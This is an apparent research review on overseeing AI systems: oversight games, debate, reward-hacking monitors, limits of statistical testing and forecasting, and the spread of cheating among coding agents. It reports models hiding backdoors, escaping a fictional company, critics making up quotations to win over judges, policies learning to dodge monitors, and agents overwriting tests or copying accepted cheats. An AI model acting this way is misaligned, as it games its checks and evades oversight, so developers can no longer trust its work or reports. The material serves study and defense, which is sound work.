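|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide as the one killer among five villagers | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept an assigned side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful behaviour in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guard | 9.4% |

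The debate figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. In Wargames, the Guard's rating rises with capability while Houdini's hardly changes. Oversight still usually fails there, because the Guard starts so far behind that its faster improvement helps only a little.

The success rates already assume the best use of intermediate overseers. In this scheme, nested scalable oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every step has to succeed. If both slopes are 1 and the Guard has a rating advantage of a over an equally capable Houdini, the chance that n equal steps all succeed is

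[1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400)]^(−n).

The next table applies this to a gap of 400 points, with invented values of a.

| Guard's advantage at equal capability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Splitting the capability gap into more steps makes each step easier, but each added step is another chance to fail. Splitting helps only if the game favours the Guard, and even then too many steps can reduce the chance of success.

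The percentages at 400 points are extrapolations. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and the calculation assumes that the straight lines continue beyond that range. Multiplying the chances for each step also assumes that failures are independent, although a flaw that gets past one overseer may well get past the next. The researchers only prompted the models to misbehave, and a model trained to evade oversight might be much better at it.

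Even the slopes need careful interpretation. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. The unfavourable slope therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at concealment. The study does establish fairly well that the same increase in capability can favour either side, depending on the task.

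### Giving a weak judge a strong critic

Debate offers a way to make the grader improve along with the model. A weak judge that can't find a flaw in a solution may still recognise it when a stronger model points it out. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

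The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell while the reward kept rising. That stability makes debate more useful than the two extra points alone would, because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop.

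Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. This made one round of criticism less effective, but letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the ordinary judge.

The critic can also hack the judge. In early trials, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic's grew until it won almost every exchange. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Under the weakened judge, the critic's output included invented quotations and accusations that the solver had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

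*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training on five pairings of models and tasks. Debate improved judgements by 7 to 16 points on three pairings and made no difference on the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

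A critic that can identify correct solutions may still struggle to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do so directly, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A stronger critic can therefore only partly compensate for a weak judge. Debate also needed more training. Mathematics has clear right answers, which could make false arguments easier to expose than in a dispute about values.

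### Monitors during training

Developers can also leave the reward as it is and add a monitor that looks for hacking, but penalising the hacks it detects can teach the model to conceal them instead of abandoning them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, examined which designs reduce this risk. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with known loopholes: programming, where it could overwrite the tests; medical advice, where it could agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis; and short biographies, where it could invent details. They ran each programming experiment ten times.

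One type of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the other was a larger language model that judged the answer. When the researchers penalised whatever the monitor flagged on the programming task, most runs still ended in hacking.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. The researchers simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time and made their mistakes at random. These suppressed hacking as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. With the 90 percent version, honest attempts scored higher on average than hacks, at about 1.25 points compared with about 0.8.

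Four language models were similarly accurate as judges before the policy was trained, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy as the policy adapted. After training, the policy solved 19.4 percent of problems honestly with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7 percent with Qwen3 235B. This is some of the most direct evidence that a better checker can withstand more optimisation, though it comes from only four judges. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

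If a policy learns to mislead the judge it trains against, switching to another judge afterwards may not reveal the problem. In three runs that trained a policy against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges that the policy had never trained against fell by 30 to 34 percent. Different language models evidently share some weaknesses, so a second judge isn't a fully independent check.

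Weak penalties hardly reduced hacking, while strong ones suppressed it but increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. In 40 percent of runs with the heaviest graded penalty, the policy ended up giving only wrong answers. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them stopped the policy from shifting its internal activity to avoid a probe, but in some runs it still learned to hack.

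Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. The model hacked in every unmonitored run when it could initially solve 20 percent of the problems, but in only 60 percent of runs when it could initially solve 49 percent. This is what one would expect if hacking competes with honest work as a way to earn reward.

Wong and colleagues combined these lessons for the other two tasks, using easier problems, a more sensitive threshold and a stronger judge. In biography writing, the ordinary judge had no effect, while the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points. In medical advice, the improved judge cut hacking by 23 points without reducing performance. An improved probe also worked in medical advice, but in biography writing it cut hacking by only 9 points. These results come from one small model and loopholes that the researchers already understood.

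### The case that checking is the bottleneck

Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. People seldom state everything they want from a program and often notice an omission only when they see the result. Any automatic check is therefore only a proxy for what they want, and the team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve.

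A good check would be practical to run at the scale training requires, cover most of what the user wants and resist manipulation. Most existing methods meet only two of these criteria. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to manipulate, but they cover little. AI judges are also easy to run at scale and cover more, but a model can learn to fool them as it gets stronger. Human experts cover a lot and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them.

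The team's remedy was to keep updating the check. During training on bug fixes, a monitor checked each attempt for known shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. Periodically, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added any it found to the monitor's list. On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share passed without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

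The overall pass rate, the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated. But the monitor that counted the shortcuts was also used in training, so part of the fall to 0.56 percent may have come from the model learning to take shortcuts that the monitor missed.

Whole software projects were harder to check. The team asked AI evaluators to pick the best of up to four versions of a project, and used the project's original tests to determine the right choice. With the first revised instructions, the evaluators chose correctly 57.9 percent of the time. Early evaluators often read the code without running it, and some fixed its bugs before scoring it or made excuses for failed tests. Better instructions raised the figure to 67.4 percent, but even more detailed ones lowered it to 59.6 percent. The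 best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4 percent.

These results support the claim that checks need constant maintenance, but they don't show that checking is harder than generating, because the team never compared the effort each requires. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide every question about what every program does. That limit applies equally to programs written by people, so it is no reason to expect the problem to worsen as AI improves.

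*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes a similar complaint about mathematics, describing verification as the slow step because AI can produce papers faster than referees can read them. The problem gets worse when agents build on one another's work, since any false lemma that a weak checker accepts can become the basis for more false results.

### Checking with the same models and more compute

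One reply is that the checker can be as capable as the generator, because it can be the same model. The blog post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer built on the same model that writes the code. They expect the reviewer and the code-writing model to improve together. They also argue that checking can take less work, since writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually requires only making and testing targeted guesses about what might fail.

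In practice, the reviewer commented on 36 percent of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent for comments on human-written code. Even when it used a small fraction of the computing needed to write the code, the reviewer found many of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed.

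That test couldn't count bugs that people had missed, which matter most if AI is to check work that people can't check themselves. The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in model-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on model-written code fell faster as its budget shrank. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may have the same blind spots in both roles. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 missed at least half of the cheating on bug-fixing tasks.

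Giving a checker more compute reduces only some of its errors. Suppose a checker has a 60 percent chance of catching any given flaw on each independent attempt. A majority vote of 15 attempts would catch 79 percent of flaws, and a vote of 101 would catch about 98 percent. But if the checker catches the same 60 percent of flaws every time and always misses the rest, extra votes change nothing.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes the same point about a checker for mathematical solutions, which votes repeatedly on each suspected error. Extra votes make its estimates more precise, but the benefit levels off. Training the checker let it reject the same share of wrong solutions as extra voting did, 58 percent, with just over a quarter of the computing.

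The talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* proposes using that computing for adversarial training, in which one model tries to trick a grader and the grader learns from its mistakes until it is hard to fool. This could remove blind spots that extra votes can't, but training the grader requires knowing which attempts were hacks, and that information is scarcest on the tasks where developers most need help.

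Researchers could measure how much computing the grader needs. According to *v and v takes on pacing the frontier*, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation has suggested studying scaling laws that relate the grader's computing to the agent's. Trębacz and colleagues varied only the reviewer's budget, so their results can't establish such a law. If the grader's computing had to grow in proportion to the agent's to keep hacking constant, checking would remain a fixed share of total computing. If it had to grow with the square of the agent's, an agent with ten times the computing would need a grader with a hundred times as much as before.

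## What can be forecast about a future system's rate of exploitation?

A developer may test a model on a few thousand tasks and then release it to do millions. Even if the grader catches every hack in the tests, the developer still has to infer how often the model will hack after release, and how often its successor will.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks and never hacks. If its true hacking rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is

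(1 − p)^1000.

A system that hacks 0.1 percent of tasks has a 37 percent chance of producing no hacks in a 1,000-task test, so a clean result would be unsurprising. That chance falls to 5 percent when the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 percent. Any higher rate would produce at least one hack more than 95 percent of the time, so 0.3 percent is the 95 percent upper bound after a clean test. Over ten million similar tasks, that bound allows up to about 30,000 hacks, though the true number could be zero.

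If a system hacks in none of n tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its hacking rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Lowering the bound to one hack in ten million tasks would take about 30 million tests without a hack.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far clean tests should shift belief between two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, 520 clean tests cut the odds in favour of the higher rate to 7 percent of their earlier value. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same tests cut the odds only to 77 percent. Clean tests are therefore good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

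Tests that try to produce the failure can be much more informative. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure succeeds 90 percent of the time on a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time on a safe one. One unsuccessful attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean tests in the 0.1 percent case. A procedure that succeeds equally often on both models provides no evidence.

The 3/n rule also holds only if attempts are independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero failure counts that developers had published. OpenAI's count came from repeated runs of one task, and Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times, so the formula doesn't apply directly to either. If 1,000 attempts consist of 20 at each of 50 tasks, and attempts at the same task always end the same way, the developer has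 only 50 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 5.8 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

### Estimating the worst cases from near misses

Some tasks in a clean test may have come much closer to a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures at a larger scale. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast has four steps:

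1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

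If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the worst query by the same factor. In the invented example below, −log p falls by a factor of 1.5, from 13.8 at 100 queries to 9.2 at 1,000. The remaining rows extend that trend.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
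| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. The near misses would still show that the worst of ten million queries could fail about one time in six.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

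They did not test reward hacking. For a coding agent, the elicitation probability of a task would be the share of repeated attempts in which the agent exploits a flaw. Estimating it could take a lot of compute if each attempt runs for hours. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures rare failures on a given query with fewer samples. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where failures are more common, and uses importance sampling to estimate the original model's failure rate.

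The forecast assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it started with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

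Schwarzer and Niekum show that a rare kind of input can cause such errors even when the distributions match. Suppose one coding task in 10,000 has a broken environment that makes honest success impossible. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of including none of these, but ten million tasks would include about 1,000. If the model hacks mainly when it can't succeed honestly, its scores on ordinary tasks are little help in predicting what it will do on those 1,000. The researchers found that fine-tuning could make a model's worst failures easier to forecast, but they tested this only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

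### Forecasting the next release

A new model changes how a system behaves as well as how often people use it. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to forecast the change in behaviour, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the real rates.

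The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a reward hack in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the rate roughly tripled when the forecast implied it would fall about sixfold. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real software, and estimate that without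 them, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

The simulation largely avoided the problem of models recognising a test. A detector classified about 5 percent of both simulated and real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from traditional evaluations. The simulation can still miss rare events, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

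### When one hack leads to another

All of these forecasts can fail when agents see each other's work, because one hack can then cause many more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The programming problems came from ImpossibleBench, so an honest solution always failed one faulty test. Agents were told not to write special cases for the tests, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

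When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

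Rejecting cheats only partly prevented later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. The record may have led agents to cheat partly by showing them how, since the only code that could pass was a cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one agent that always cheated. No work in these networks was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether a hack spreads depends heavily on the task.

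A cheat has also spread in a similar way without being planted. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematics problems. After they had solved 37 correctly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

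When agents copy each other's hacks, a test with no hacks can lead to too low an estimate of the hacking rate. Suppose teams have 100 agents that act one after another, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the first in its team to hack. Once a hack is in the record, each later agent copies it with a probability of 94 percent. The average is then about 4.6 hacks per team, or 4.6 percent of agents, compared with 0.1 percent if they worked alone. Yet ten such teams, with 1,000 agents in total, would have no hacks 37 percent of the time. In that case, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.3 percent, about a fifteenth of the true average rate.

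### How far to trust a trend

The best argument for extrapolating is that some forecasts have passed tests set in advance. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula held at 60,000 answers, and Deng and colleagues predicted when hacking would begin under training plans they had not used to fit their simulator.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, add a test of what happens when a developer changes the reward. They predict that a feature of the answers, such as length or the number of headings, will change in proportion to

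Cov(f, Δr),

where f is the amount of the feature in an answer, Δr is the change in that answer's reward, and the covariance is over answers to the same prompt. If the edited reward model favours answers with more headings, training should produce more headings. The developer can calculate this before training, from samples of the current model's answers.

Wang and colleagues committed to their forecasts before 54 training runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast had a consistent sign. Their planned analysis excluded two of the eight edited reward models because answers grew uncontrollably long, so the success rate leaves out the most extreme behaviour.

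They also ranked the edits by how much each would change the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The ranking was nearly right for the first 30 steps but had reversed by step 200. The ranking did hold for three real upgrades of the reward model. A forecast that is accurate for a small number of steps can therefore be misleading over a larger number, even when the model and the reward stay the same.

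The arguments against extrapolation mostly concern changes that earlier data would not show. A phase transition may occur in models just larger than any tested. An exploit that nobody has seen has no measured rate to extrapolate from, and a new tool can suddenly make one possible. If newer models recognise tests more often, a downward trend in exploitation may hold only in tests. These objections affect some forecasts much more than others.

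| What changes | Evidence that forecasting can work | Main reason it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| More optimisation against the same reward | Formulas and simulations that passed advance tests | The relationship changes further into training |
| More uses of the same model | Jones and colleagues' forecasts, up to 90,000 queries | Rare kinds of task, and agents that copy each other |
| The next model, with similar uses | OpenAI's simulation, usually within a factor of five | Different tools, new exploits and recognition of tests |
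| A much more capable model with new powers | Very little | Sudden changes and exploits absent from all earlier data |

A developer can reasonably use a trend to choose when to stop a training run or which reward model to try first, because mistakes in these choices do little harm and are soon visible. The same trend is a poor reason to give a much stronger model unsupervised access to important systems.

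### Choosing what to track and how much margin to leave

A single exploit rate is too little to track from one model to the next. Developers would learn more from five measurements:

- the exploit rate on tasks of matched difficulty, with the number of independent tasks
- how often the model can find and use a flaw when it has permission
- the share of the newest model's hacks that the checker misses
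- the exploit rate after an agent sees another agent's accepted hack
- the error in the previous forecast, measured after release

The second measurement can give warning while the exploit rate is still low. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, checkpoints that rarely hacked but understood the exploits well soon hacked more than checkpoints that understood them less well but had already been hacking in 15 to 30 percent of attempts.

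When an AI judge provides the reward, developers can also look for likely exploits before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures how often the judge accepts a given worthless answer and how often the starting model produces that kind of answer. The exact wording matters because the judge's acceptance rate for one answer can differ from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points.

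The margin below a safety threshold should reflect the errors of past forecasts. Suppose a developer will accept one hack in 1,000 tasks, the monitor catches 80 percent of hacks, and the real rate could be five times the forecast. The upper bound on the detected rate then has to be below

0.001 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.00016,

which takes about 19,000 independent tests without a detected hack. Allowing for a 21-fold error, like the one for calculator hacking, raises this to about 79,000. The threshold itself should depend on volume and harm, since one hack in 1,000 still means 10,000 hacks in ten million tasks. For hacks that could cause severe damage, the required number of tests soon becomes impractical, so developers need safeguards that work even if the forecast is wrong, such as limits on what an agent can access.

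Cawley's article "The end of reward hacking?" covers the low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. A falling rate doesn't by itself justify less checking. If the rate falls tenfold while use grows twentyfold, the number of hacks doubles. Developers should also avoid reducing checks if the fall appears only on old benchmarks or in tests the model recognises, or if the model has become better at finding exploits when allowed to look for them. The same applies if nobody has measured how many of the new model's hacks the checker misses.

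A developer can more easily justify checking low-stakes work less when hacking has also fallen on harder tasks and in real use, and when the checker still catches hacks that people plant to test it. The developer can then reduce checks gradually while auditing a random sample to detect a rise in hacking.

When agents share work, one agent's output needs to be checked as it reaches the others. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before code is accepted. In one experiment with a single cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once a cheat had been accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated even after a warning.
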